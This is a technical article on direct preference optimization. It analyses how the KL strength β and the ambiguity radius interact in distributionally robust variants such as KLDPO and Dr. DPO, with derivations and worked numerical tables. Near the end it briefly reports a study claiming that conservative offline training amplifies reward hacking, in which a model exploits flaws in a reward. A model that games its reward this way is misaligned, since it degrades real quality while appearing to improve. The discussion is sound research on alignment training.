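# How the ambiguity radius and the KL strength β interact in distributionally robust direct preference optimization

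## What do β and the ambiguity radius each control?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, y_w and y_l, where an annotator preferred y_w. Developers apply DPO after pre-training to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. A coefficient β sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to a fixed reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

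Distributionally robust versions of DPO add a second setting, the ambiguity radius ρ. The people who use a model may not share the preferences of the people who labelled its training data, so these versions minimize the loss under the least favorable data distribution within distance ρ of the training distribution. Both settings make training more cautious in some sense, and in the versions treated here both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. β governs the divergence between distributions over responses, while ρ limits the divergence between distributions over preference pairs.

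### Preference pairs, the reference model and β

Before DPO, the usual way to train on preferences had two stages: fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single classification loss can replace both stages. Their derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the difference in reward determines the chance of a preference:

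P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

The other ingredient is the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z)). It is the average, under P, of the log-ratio between the two distributions. It equals zero when they agree and becomes infinite when P allows an outcome that Q rules out. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The reinforcement-learning stage seeks a policy π (the language model, regarded as a distribution over responses) that maximizes

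E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E denotes an average and π_ref is the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers. This problem has a closed-form solution, in which the reference probabilities are multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one and is too expensive to compute, since it runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Solved for the reward, it gives r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term in Z(x) cancels. What remains is a probability of preference that depends on the language model and the reference model alone, and maximum likelihood then yields the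 DPO loss. Three quantities describe it for a single pair:

- the log-ratio margin h = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)), in nats, where π_θ is the model in training;
- the reward margin m = βh;
- the DPO loss ℓ = −log σ(m).

Plain DPO minimizes the average of ℓ over the dataset. This objective has no KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, in restating the derivation, that π_ref keeps the constraint implicitly. When training starts from the reference model, h is initially zero for every pair, so every loss equals log 2, about 0.693. A loss above that value means the model has moved towards the rejected response.

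Suppose that 80 percent of annotators prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model the reward difference is then log 4, about 1.39, and a policy that fits the data must have m = 1.39. With β = 0.5 this requires h = 2.8, which means that the trained model multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 16. With β = 0.1 it requires h = 13.9, and the factor is about a million. For a given reward difference, a larger β therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference. But if a pair occurs once, with one label, the data do not fix the reward difference, because the loss keeps falling as m grows and no finite margin minimizes it. In that case β still sets the reward margin per nat of departure from the reference, but how far the model moves depends on the length of training.

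The gradient of the loss for one pair is −β·σ(−m)·∇h. The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the model's implicit reward assigns to the wrong ranking, so plain DPO already gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly than to pairs it ranks well, before any robust method changes the weights. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, removing this factor could make the model degenerate.

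### The ambiguity set

Distributionally robust optimization replaces the average loss over the training data by a worst case. It takes every data distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution, finds the one on which the model does worst, and trains the model against that. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the idea to DPO with the objective

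min over θ of max over P of E_P[ℓ], subject to D(P, P°) ≤ ρ.

P° is the distribution of the training data, D measures distance, and the distributions that satisfy the constraint form the ambiguity set. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies this problem as an explicit robust program with two decision variables, the policy parameters and the preference distribution. When ρ = 0, the set contains only the training distribution, so the objective is plain DPO.

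A data point here is a prompt, two responses and a label, so the ambiguity set can cover changes in what people ask as well as in what they prefer. The changes it actually includes depend on D. A KL ambiguity set around a finite dataset contains only reweightings of that dataset, because any distribution that includes an unseen pair is infinitely far away. If annotators preferred the longer answer in every pair, no KL radius would add a pair in which someone preferred the shorter one. A Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved between data points, allows new points. Xu and colleagues built a second method, WDPO, on this distance. Its practical version adds to the DPO loss a penalty proportional to the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. This version doesn't assign weights to pairs, so it has no counterpart to the temperature discussed below.

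Suppose one group of annotators supplied 10 percent of the pairs in a dataset. Raising that share to 30 percent, with the mix inside each group unchanged, requires a KL radius of about 0.15 nats. For n equally weighted pairs, the largest KL divergence that reweighting can produce is log n, which is reached by putting all the weight on one pair.

### From a radius to weights

The inner maximum looks hard, since it ranges over a whole family of distributions. For the KL divergence it reduces to a search over one number. Write L for the ratio of P to P° at each data point, so that L is the weight of that point, with average one. The problem is to maximize E[Lℓ] subject to E[L log L] ≤ ρ and E[L] = 1, with averages over the training distribution. Attach a multiplier λ to the divergence constraint. For a given λ the quantity to maximize is

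λρ + E[Lℓ] − λE[L log L].

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero, and using the condition that the weights average one, gives

L = exp(ℓ/λ)/E[exp(ℓ/λ)].

The worst-case distribution multiplies each pair's training weight by an exponential of its loss. This is the Gibbs or exponential-tilting form, familiar well beyond language models; it appears, for instance, as the worst-case prior in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026). Substituting the weights back cancels the terms in Lℓ and leaves the KL dual:

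max over P of E_P[ℓ] = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)] }.

Xu and colleagues derive the same expression from a general duality result for divergences of this type. The multiplier λ acts as a temperature. A high λ weights the pairs nearly equally, while a low λ concentrates the weight on the pairs with the largest losses.

The resemblance to the earlier closed form is exact. There, the reference model's probabilities were multiplied by exp(r/β); here, the training distribution is multiplied by exp(ℓ/λ). β is the temperature of a tilt over responses, and λ is the temperature of a tilt over preference pairs. In the complete objective one sits inside the other:

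min over θ and λ of { λρ + λ log E[σ(βh)^(−1/λ)] }.

β first converts log-ratio margins into losses, and the robust part then acts on those losses.

### Fixing the radius or fixing the temperature

Differentiating the dual with respect to the temperature λ shows that the infimum is attained where the tilted distribution lies exactly ρ away from the training distribution. If the radius stays fixed, the temperature therefore has to change whenever the losses do. However, when ρ is large enough for the worst case to consist solely of the highest-loss pairs, the best λ is zero. Xu and colleagues set this case aside because such pairs normally have so little probability that only an unreasonably large radius would reach it. That is fair for a whole dataset but less secure for a small batch, since with eight pairs and a single highest loss the threshold is log 8, about 2.1 nats.

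The alternative is to fix the temperature, called τ here, and let the radius follow. This corresponds to a different problem, in which the adversary may choose any distribution but pays for the distance:

max over P of { E_P[ℓ] − τ·KL(P‖P°) } = τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)].

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers both the KL ball with a fixed radius and, in work on optimal control, an adversary that faces only a KL penalty. The two forms are interchangeable at any one point in training, because each radius below the ceiling has a matching temperature as long as the losses differ, but they are not interchangeable over a whole training run.

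For example, two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 have weights of 0.58 and 1.42 at temperature τ = 1, which implies a radius ρ of 0.092 nats. If further training divides both losses by ten and τ stays at 1, the weights move to 0.96 and 1.04 and the implied radius drops to 0.001, so most of the robustness is lost. If ρ is held at 0.092 instead, the weights stay at 0.58 and 1.42 and the temperature falls to 0.1. For mild tilts, ρ ≈ Var(ℓ)/(2τ²), so the radius shrinks in proportion to the variance of the losses unless τ falls in proportion to their standard deviation.

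Xu and colleagues prove their statistical guarantees for the objective with a fixed ρ. For example, they show that the error in the robust parameters shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO. Their training algorithm, however, takes τ as its input and has no ρ. This takes less computation because it avoids a search for λ at every step, but readers can't determine from τ alone which ambiguity set the model trained against.

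### Two objectives with opposite tilts

KLDPO, the KL method of Xu and colleagues, gives each preference pair a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the pair's loss, so high-loss pairs count more. It then normalizes the weights and minimizes the weighted sum of the losses. (The published formula first subtracts the mean loss, which doesn't change the normalized weights.) The method is meant to protect users whose preferences the training data under-represent. If most annotators favor one kind of answer, plain DPO fits the majority and leaves the minority's pairs with high losses, and KLDPO gives those pairs more weight.

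Dr. DPO has another purpose. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, wanted to protect training against pairwise noise, meaning pairs in which the preferred and rejected labels are the wrong way round. (They also interpret β itself as a robustness parameter, which is a separate claim.) Their loss is

−β′ log E[exp(−ℓ/β′)],

and it gives weights proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′). High-loss pairs lose weight. As β′ grows, the weights even out and the gradient approaches that of plain DPO.

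The two papers describe these opposite procedures in the same words. Xu and colleagues look for the best policy under the worst-case data distribution, and Wu and colleagues likewise present their method as optimization against the worst case. The disagreement comes from what each maximizes. The inner problem of KLDPO maximizes the loss. The inner problem of Dr. DPO maximizes the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the loss, and so finds the distribution on which the model does best. Written as a penalty problem, the Dr. DPO loss equals

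min over P of { E_P[ℓ] + β′·KL(P‖P°) }.

Here the distribution and the policy are both chosen to move the objective in the same direction. Wu and colleagues defend their usage in an appendix, where they describe the inner step of robust optimization as maximizing some criterion, traditionally a loss, that can vary between applications. The label is consistent with that definition, but it does not imply the usual guarantee. The KLDPO objective with a fixed radius is, by construction, an upper bound on the loss under every distribution in the ambiguity set. Wu and colleagues also prove an upper bound, but on the expected log-likelihood. Reversing the sign gives a lower bound on the loss under another distribution in the set, which does not limit how large that loss can be.

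Their toy example of this tilt has two pairs with log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and the second pair has a flipped label. At β′ = 0.1 the weights are about 2 and 0, so training nearly ignores the flipped pair. KLDPO at τ = 0.1 gives the same two pairs weights proportional to exp(1) and exp(10), which are about 0 and 2 after normalization.

Which method is better here depends on why the second pair has a high loss. Dr. DPO discards the pair, while KLDPO trains on almost nothing else. This favors Dr. DPO if an annotator clicked the wrong button, and KLDPO if the pair records a minority's sincere view. The loss is 1.0 in both cases, and neither method uses any other information about the pair. Dr. DPO also needs a model that has already learned some of the preferences. Wu and colleagues note that a flipped label pushes the log-likelihood below log σ(0), or −0.693, but this holds only if the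 model would rank the pair correctly under its true label. At the reference model, flipped and correctly labeled pairs have identical losses.

### The gradient coefficient of a pair

A single formula covers both methods. Since ℓ = −log σ(m), the KLDPO weight exp(ℓ/τ) equals σ(m)^(−1/τ). Multiplying the normalized weight by the ordinary DPO gradient gives each pair the coefficient

c = β·σ(−m)·σ(m)^(−1/τ) / mean of σ(m)^(−1/τ),

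where the mean runs over the batch or dataset. The update raises h for that pair in proportion to c. For Dr. DPO the exponent becomes +1/β′ in both places. For the toy pairs, with reward margins of about 2.25 and −0.54, the formula gives these values:

| Objective | Weight, first pair | Weight, second pair | Coefficient, first pair | Coefficient, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 1 | 0.095β | 0.632β |
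| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.58 | 1.42 | 0.055β | 0.899β |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.0002 | 2.00 | 0.00002β | 1.264β |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.135β | 0.365β |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.0002 | 0.190β | 0.0002β |

At β′ = 1, the default that Wu and colleagues recommend, Dr. DPO still learns more from the suspect pair than from the clean one. Its bias toward difficult pairs is smaller than plain DPO's, with a ratio of 2.7 instead of 6.6. It learns more from the clean pair only at the lower temperature.

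In plain DPO the factor σ(−m) can never exceed one, however badly the model ranks a pair. KLDPO removes that limit. For strongly negative m its numerator grows like exp(−m/τ), and only the shared denominator offsets this growth. Under Dr. DPO the numerator rises to a peak at m = −log β′ and then falls. For β′ = 1 the peak is at m = 0, on pairs where the model favors neither response more than the reference does. For β′ = 0.1 it moves to m = 2.3, on pairs that the model already ranks correctly with probability 0.91.

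For KLDPO, the formula assumes that the code treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, which gives the correct gradient of τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)]. The published pseudocode does not specify whether to do this. Differentiating through the weights as well would multiply each coefficient by 1 + (ℓ − ℓ̄)/τ, where ℓ̄ is the weighted mean loss. This factor can be large when τ is small, and it is negative for pairs whose losses are more than τ below ℓ̄, so the update would lower their margins.

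### What "conservative" means

A larger β is more conservative in that it keeps the trained model's behavior closer to the reference model's. One can check this by measuring the divergence between the two models on sampled responses, without considering any other population. Training with a large β and an ambiguity radius of ρ = 0 keeps the model near its starting point but makes no allowance for a mix of preferences different from the one in the training data.

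A conservative ambiguity radius means a large ρ or, in KLDPO, a small τ. It guards against the reweightings of the training pairs that the radius allows, so the appropriate check is the loss on the worst of those reweightings. A conservative radius does not require the model to stay close to the reference, and with a small β the model may move far from it to reduce its highest losses.

Wu and colleagues use "conservative" in yet another sense, to describe a small β′, because it reduces the influence of pairs that may be mislabelled. They call a large β′ risk-tolerant. A developer who moves from KLDPO to Dr. DPO and lowers the temperature to be careful will therefore shift weight away from the pairs that KLDPO would have given more weight.

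## Is β itself a form of robustness?

Wu and colleagues argue that plain DPO is already distributionally robust and that a smaller β makes it more so. A line of work in reinforcement learning finds instead that a larger β, which strengthens the same KL penalty, protects the policy against a wider range of errors in the reward. The two claims are compatible because the first concerns a set of policies and the second a set of reward functions.

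### A ball of policies around the reference model

Theorem 3.1 of Wu and colleagues starts from a constrained problem:

max over π of E_π[r], subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ η.

The radius η limits how far the policy may move from the reference model. A multiplier on this constraint plays the role of β, and the solution has the same closed form as in DPO. Each radius therefore has a matching coefficient β*(η). Their Lemma 3.2 gives its value as

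β* = √(Var_ref(r)/(2η)),

where Var_ref(r) is the variance of the reward over responses from the reference model. A smaller β corresponds to a larger radius. Wu and colleagues argue that a noisier reference model calls for a larger radius, and they describe β as a "noise reflector" for this reason.

In robust optimization, an adversary chooses the distribution within the ball. Here the distribution is the policy itself, chosen to maximize reward, so the ball is a search region. Enlarging it can only raise the reward that the policy attains, whereas enlarging an ambiguity set can only worsen the worst case. Wu and colleagues come close to saying this in an appendix, where they describe the maximization as exploring around the reference model for maximal reward. They locate the "min" of the usual min-max problem in the fitting of the Bradley–Terry model. But that fitting step minimizes a classification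 loss, while the other step maximizes a reward, so they don't compete over a single quantity.

The square-root formula comes from *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian and colleagues, 2019), which describes how to learn a decision policy from the logs of an earlier system, such as a recommender. This problem does have an adversary, which reweights the logged decisions towards those with high loss, within a KL radius. The formula approximates the temperature of the adversary's weights, and it follows from solving the earlier approximation, ρ ≈ Var(ℓ)/(2τ²), for τ. Although the adversarial interpretation does not carry over to β, the algebra does, because maximizing an average within a KL ball is the same calculation for a loss and for a reward.

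Faury and colleagues derive the formula from a second-order expansion and write it with an approximation sign. Wu and colleagues replace that sign with an equals sign, which matters at small β, as the example below shows.

### Noise in the supervised stage

Wu and colleagues support their reading with two experiments that damage the reference model but leave the preference pairs unchanged. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. For the noisy condition, they lowered the quality of the supervised data by mixing in text from GPT-2-large before fine-tuning. They describe the noise in the main text as low-quality pairs in the training data, but specify in the appendix that the DPO data stayed the same. When they replaced all of the supervised data with GPT-2-large text, models trained with β = 0.01 outperformed those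 trained with β = 0.1.

The other experiment used Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues that each end in two responses and a preference label. Wu and colleagues replaced a share of the preferred responses in the supervised stage with the rejected ones. They measured how often GPT-4 favored the model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer. The best β fell as the share of rejected responses rose.

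Both findings fit the search-region reading, and explaining them does not require an adversary. DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(reward difference/β), which is a factor of 16 in the earlier example with a reward difference of 1.39 and β = 0.5. If the reference model gives the two responses equal odds, the trained model favors the better one 16 to 1. If poor supervised data have made the reference model favor the worse response 20 to 1, the same β leaves the trained model still slightly in favor of that response. Reaching 16 to 1 for the better response then takes a factor of 320, which requires β = 0.24. The optimal β falls only because the reference model starts out worse.

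Another result on IMDB supports this. At a given KL divergence below about 10 nats, the model with a good reference had higher reward than the model with a poor one, but beyond 10 nats their rewards were similar. Moving far enough from the poor reference could therefore overcome its disadvantage. Lowering β did not make up for mislabelled preferences in the same way. Wu and colleagues found that with 40 percent of labels flipped, plain DPO stayed below its noise-free performance even at a lower β.

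### An adversary who changes the reward

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) studies the penalized objective E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) and derives an adversary from the penalty. The paper writes the penalty's coefficient as 1/β, so its β is the inverse of DPO's. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the same inverse convention, so "increasing β" can mean opposite things in different papers. The formulas here use DPO's β.

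The derivation needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Choose any function Δ(y) over responses, and tilt the reference model by it to obtain

q(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β) / E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

Expanding KL(π‖q) ≥ 0 and multiplying by β gives

β·KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_π[Δ] − β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

The two sides are equal when q = π, which happens at Δ = β log(π/π_ref). The penalty is therefore the largest value that the right-hand side can take. Substituting this into the objective turns the maximum into a minimum:

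E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] }.

Adding a constant to Δ changes nothing, so one can choose the constant that makes the logarithm zero. The objective then equals

min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ], subject to E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

An adversary subtracts Δ from the reward, within the limits set by the constraint. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective is the best reply to this adversary, and it earns at least the value of that objective under every modified reward the constraint allows. Brekelmans and colleagues trace the result to earlier work and restate a theorem from *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) that expresses the optimum of the penalized problem as a dual problem over reward perturbations.

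The set grows with β. By Jensen's inequality, a perturbation that satisfies the constraint at one β also satisfies it at every larger β. The adversary can cut a single response's reward by at most β log(1/π_ref(y)), so this limit is highest for responses that the reference model rarely produces. For a response with a reference probability of one in a million, the limit is 13.8β. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated on such rare responses.

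The worst-case Δ is β log(π/π_ref), which is DPO's implicit reward. The adversary therefore narrows the reward gap between the two responses in a preference pair by their implicit reward margin m. At the optimum, it removes the whole gap, and every response has the same modified reward.

Papers in this literature have also disagreed about whether stronger regularization makes a policy more or less robust. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that a policy trained with an entropy bonus maximizes a lower bound on a robust objective. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, that paper's appendix also suggests that stronger regularization can make the policy less robust. The appendix reaches this result because it omits the reference distribution π_ref, so the constraint becomes Σ exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1. With two responses, even Δ = 0 violates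 this constraint, since the sum is 2, and only increases in reward are allowed. Restoring π_ref puts the original reward back in the set and removes this effect.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the result in a small grid world where an agent collects a reward of 5 and loses 1 for stepping into water. Under strong regularization, the agent hedges against large perturbations but achieves a lower objective value. Under weak regularization, it follows a nearly deterministic route. The experiment only displays the perturbations that the formula assigns to each policy, so it does not test whether the guarantee is useful.

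### A two-response example

Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and their estimated rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal policy then depends on β as follows, with the last column applying the square-root formula to the KL divergence in the third:

| β | Probability of the better response | KL from the reference (nats) | Largest cut to one reward | Guaranteed average reward | β by the square-root formula |
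|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.0012 | 6.93 | 0.512 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.693 | 0.620 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.931 | 0.42 |

As β falls, the policy's search region grows from 0.0012 to 0.693 nats, while the largest cut the adversary can make shrinks from 6.93 to 0.069. The formula in Lemma 3.2 is accurate for small departures but wrong by a factor of four at β = 0.1. It also gives a positive β for any radius above log 2 (0.693 nats), even though the constraint has no effect there because no policy in this example can move that far.

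At β = 1, the worst-case perturbation lowers the better reward by 0.38 and raises the other by 0.62, which makes both equal to 0.62. If the true rewards are instead 0.4 and 1.73, the perturbation lies inside the adversary's set at β = 1 but outside it at β = 0.1. The policy with β = 1 then gets an average reward of 0.76, which is above its guarantee of 0.62. The policy with β = 0.1 gets 0.40, less than half of the 0.931 it would get in the worst case within its own smaller set.

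The guarantee covers only perturbations that don't lower the reference model's average reward. This follows again from Jensen's inequality, which gives E_ref[Δ] ≤ 0 for every allowed perturbation. The adversary must therefore offset each cut with an increase elsewhere. If the first reward falls to 0.4 and the second stays at 0, the reference model's average falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The policy with β = 1 then earns 0.29.

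This explains why the two literatures recommend moving β in opposite directions. As β grows, the guaranteed reward approaches the reference model's average reward, which is 0.5 here. That is a sensible fallback when the reference model is good and the reward estimates are doubtful. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the reference model was bad and the preference data were unchanged, so the fallback was worth little and a small β did better. A developer choosing whether to raise or lower β therefore has to decide whether the reward or the reference model is less reliable. Neither argument involves reweighting the preference pairs, which the ambiguity radius ρ controls.

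### Labels that never disagree

The duality takes the reward as given, but DPO infers it from preferences. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out that DPO still relies on the approximation of replacing pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards. This approximation breaks down when annotators are unanimous. According to the summary of the paper's claim in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), DPO then overfits the preference data and ignores the KL term.

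Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement of 99.9 percent implies a reward difference of 6.9, about five times the difference at 80 percent, and unanimity implies an infinite one. With β = 0.5, agreement of 99.9 percent requires a log-ratio margin h of 13.8 nats, about the same as β = 0.1 requires at 80 percent. A pair with a single label is unanimous, so no finite margin minimizes its loss at any β, and the optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero. The adversary can reduce the reward difference by only a finite amount, so the difference stays infinite and β has no influence on the optimum.

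It still affects the path towards it. Treat h as a free parameter that gradient descent raises from zero in very small steps, and let t be the number of steps times the learning rate. Then dh/dt = β·σ(−βh), and the solution satisfies

βh + exp(βh) − 1 = β²t.

At t = 100, the margin is 4.4 nats for β = 0.1 and 6.3 nats for β = 0.5, so the larger β has moved the model further from the reference. By t = 10,000 the order has reversed, with margins of 46 nats for β = 0.1 and 16 nats for β = 0.5. Early in training β mainly scales the gradient, but later a large β makes the loss flatten at a smaller h. An optimizer that rescales gradients, such as Adam, would remove much of the early difference. Either way, comparing β values after one epoch also compares how far each run has progressed.

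Real training is less extreme. A dataset such as Anthropic HH has one label per dialogue, but a language model shares its parameters across pairs, so similar pairs with opposite labels can keep the margins finite. The limit matters most when a model has enough capacity and training time to fit individual pairs.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), the alternative proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, gives β a lasting effect. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives its loss as (βh − 1/2)², which is smallest when the margin h is 1/(2β). Even with unanimous labels, the margin therefore stops at 5 nats for β = 0.1 and at 1 nat for β = 0.5. The survey also mentions a synthetic bandit experiment, a choice among a few fixed options, in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

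A finite margin does not guarantee that the model as a whole stays close to the reference. *Preference as Reward* points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.1. If the preferred response falls to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.00007, the margin is the required 5 nats, yet nearly all of their combined probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. The KL divergence may then be much larger than one would infer from the margin, so a robustness argument based on that divergence is no longer convincing.

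### β in practice

A sweep over β by Wu and colleagues shows that the effect of a given value depends on the divergence it is used with. They trained models with plain DPO on Anthropic HH, using KL and several other divergences. With KL, the win rate rose from 54.4 percent at β = 0.1 to 55.4 percent at β = 0.15, a small change for which they give no error bars. With three α-divergences, β = 0.1 gave win rates between 41 and 45 percent, but values of 0.0001 or 0.000001 raised them to between 55 and 58 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that tuning β matters more than the choice of divergence.

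*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) takes a different view. It proposes χPO, a chi-squared version of preference optimization, to avoid overoptimization, where a model improves on an imperfect reward while its real quality declines. In the general formula of Wu and colleagues, the implicit reward equals β times the derivative of the function that defines the divergence. Making a response 100 times as probable as under the reference therefore adds 4.6β to its implicit reward with KL and 99β with a chi-squared divergence. With chi-squared, the model can fit the same reward difference with a much smaller increase in probability, which restrains it where KL is most permissive.

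Other methods keep the KL form and vary β during training. *MixDPO* (2026) describes β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch according to data quality, and an earlier method that scales individual pairs by how ambiguous they are. MixDPO itself treats preference strength as a random variable distributed over the population. In that model, β partly describes how people choose, as well as restraining the policy.

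*AdaDPO* (2026) uses separate coefficients for the preferred and rejected responses, set so that their updates match. With a shared β, the gradient with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, so the rejected response tends to receive the larger update. *Se-DPO* (2026) varies β by token, and a smaller value lets the policy depart further from the reference at that position.

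These changes affect the robustness interpretation to different degrees. If β is constant within each pair, Z(x) still cancels, as DPO requires. With separate coefficients β_w and β_l for the two responses, the term (β_w − β_l) log Z(x) would remain in the derivation. *Se-DPO* acknowledges a similar problem for its token-level terms. In such cases, the trained model is no longer the exact solution of a KL-penalized problem, so the reward-adversary guarantee does not transfer to it directly.

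Whether a large β remains protective when training continues is also disputed. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) claims that conservative offline training amplifies reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, during later online training. It trains DPO checkpoints further on mathematics problems against an ensemble of reward models. The penalty in the online stage is also proportional to β, so comparing β values changes both stages at once, and any difference can't be attributed to the offline stage alone. The duality does not rule out such an effect, because its guarantee applies to a fixed policy, and further training changes the policy.

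## How does changing β alter the strength of a fixed robustness setting?

Changing β in KLDPO while keeping the temperature τ fixed also changes how strongly the method reweights the preference pairs. The weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), so they depend on the differences between losses divided by τ. At τ = 0.1, the reweighting is strong when the losses in a batch differ by 1 and mild when they differ by 0.01. β changes these differences by scaling the reward margin m = βh. Derivations and numbers below without a named source are new calculations from the published formulas.

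### From a temperature to a radius

The penalized form of the robust loss is τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)]. When τ is large compared with the differences between losses, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives

τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)] = E[ℓ] + Var(ℓ)/(2τ) + terms of order 1/τ².

To this order, KLDPO minimizes the average loss plus a penalty on the variance of the losses. Each pair's weight, scaled so that the weights average one, is about 1 + (ℓ − E[ℓ])/τ. For a mild reweighting, the KL divergence is half the variance of these weights, which gives the earlier approximation for the implied radius:

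ρ ≈ Var(ℓ)/(2τ²), and for a fixed radius τ ≈ √(Var(ℓ)/(2ρ)).

Substituting this temperature into the KL dual gives a worst-case loss of about E[ℓ] + √(2ρ·Var(ℓ)). Faury and colleagues state an asymptotic version of this result for a family of divergences, without the factor of 2 under the root. Their version suits a divergence scaled like chi-squared, but the KL divergence as defined here requires the 2.

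*Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) applies the square-root formula to contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching pairs of inputs from non-matching ones. It concludes that tuning the temperature is essentially adjusting the radius. This is true while the variance stays the same, but not when a developer compares two values of β. Faury and colleagues instead conclude from the formula that the temperature should change along with the policy parameters during training. The appendix of Xu and colleagues supports this in principle, because the temperature in their formal theorem solves an equation that contains the radius and every loss. However, the informal version of the theorem in the main text calls the temperature "some constant", and the algorithm holds it fixed.

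The expansion fails when τ is small. *RAD-TFM* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, proves that the divergence rises steadily as τ falls, towards an upper limit of −log P(A), where A is the set of points with the highest loss. The approximation Var(ℓ)/(2τ²) grows without bound as τ falls, so it can give a radius that no reweighting of the data could reach.

### How β scales the losses

At h = 0 the loss equals log 2, and its slope with respect to m is −1/2. For margins near zero, therefore,

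ℓ ≈ log 2 − βh/2.

The constant log 2 is the same for every pair and cancels from the weights. The variance of the losses is then about β²Var(h)/4, and the implied radius becomes

ρ ≈ β²Var(h)/(8τ²).

In this range the weights are proportional to exp(−βh/(2τ)), so they depend on β and τ only through the ratio β/τ. If β falls tenfold while h and τ stay the same, each weight's distance from one shrinks about tenfold, and the implied radius shrinks about a hundredfold. The change in the weights is the better guide to what happens to the gradient.

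Further from zero, the slope is −σ(−m), which never exceeds 1 in size, so the losses of two pairs differ by at most β times the difference in their log-ratio margins. In their theory, Xu and colleagues confine the policy parameters to a ball of radius B, which keeps h between −4B and 4B and all losses within 4βB of one another. With B = 1 and τ = 1, one pair can receive at most 1.49 times the weight of another at β = 0.1, and at most 1.04 times at β = 0.01.

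### A worked example with four pairs

Take four pairs with log-ratio margins of 20, 10, 0 and −10 nats. On the fourth pair the model has moved the wrong way. Multiplying h by β and applying ℓ = log(1 + exp(−m)) gives these losses:

| h (nats) | m at β = 0.1 | ℓ at β = 0.1 | m at β = 0.01 | ℓ at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
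| −10 | −1 | 1.313 | −0.1 | 0.744 |

The variance of the losses is 0.206 at β = 0.1 and 0.0030 at β = 0.01. The ratio is 69 instead of 100 because the loss curve flattens for the two well-ranked pairs.

At τ = 1, exp(ℓ) equals 1 + exp(−m). For β = 0.1, the values are 1.135, 1.368, 2 and 3.718, which add up to 8.221, so the hardest pair receives 3.718/8.221 = 0.452 of the total weight. For β = 0.01, the values are 1.819, 1.905, 2 and 2.105, which add up to 7.829, so the hardest pair receives 2.105/7.829 = 0.269, barely more than its 0.25 share in plain DPO.

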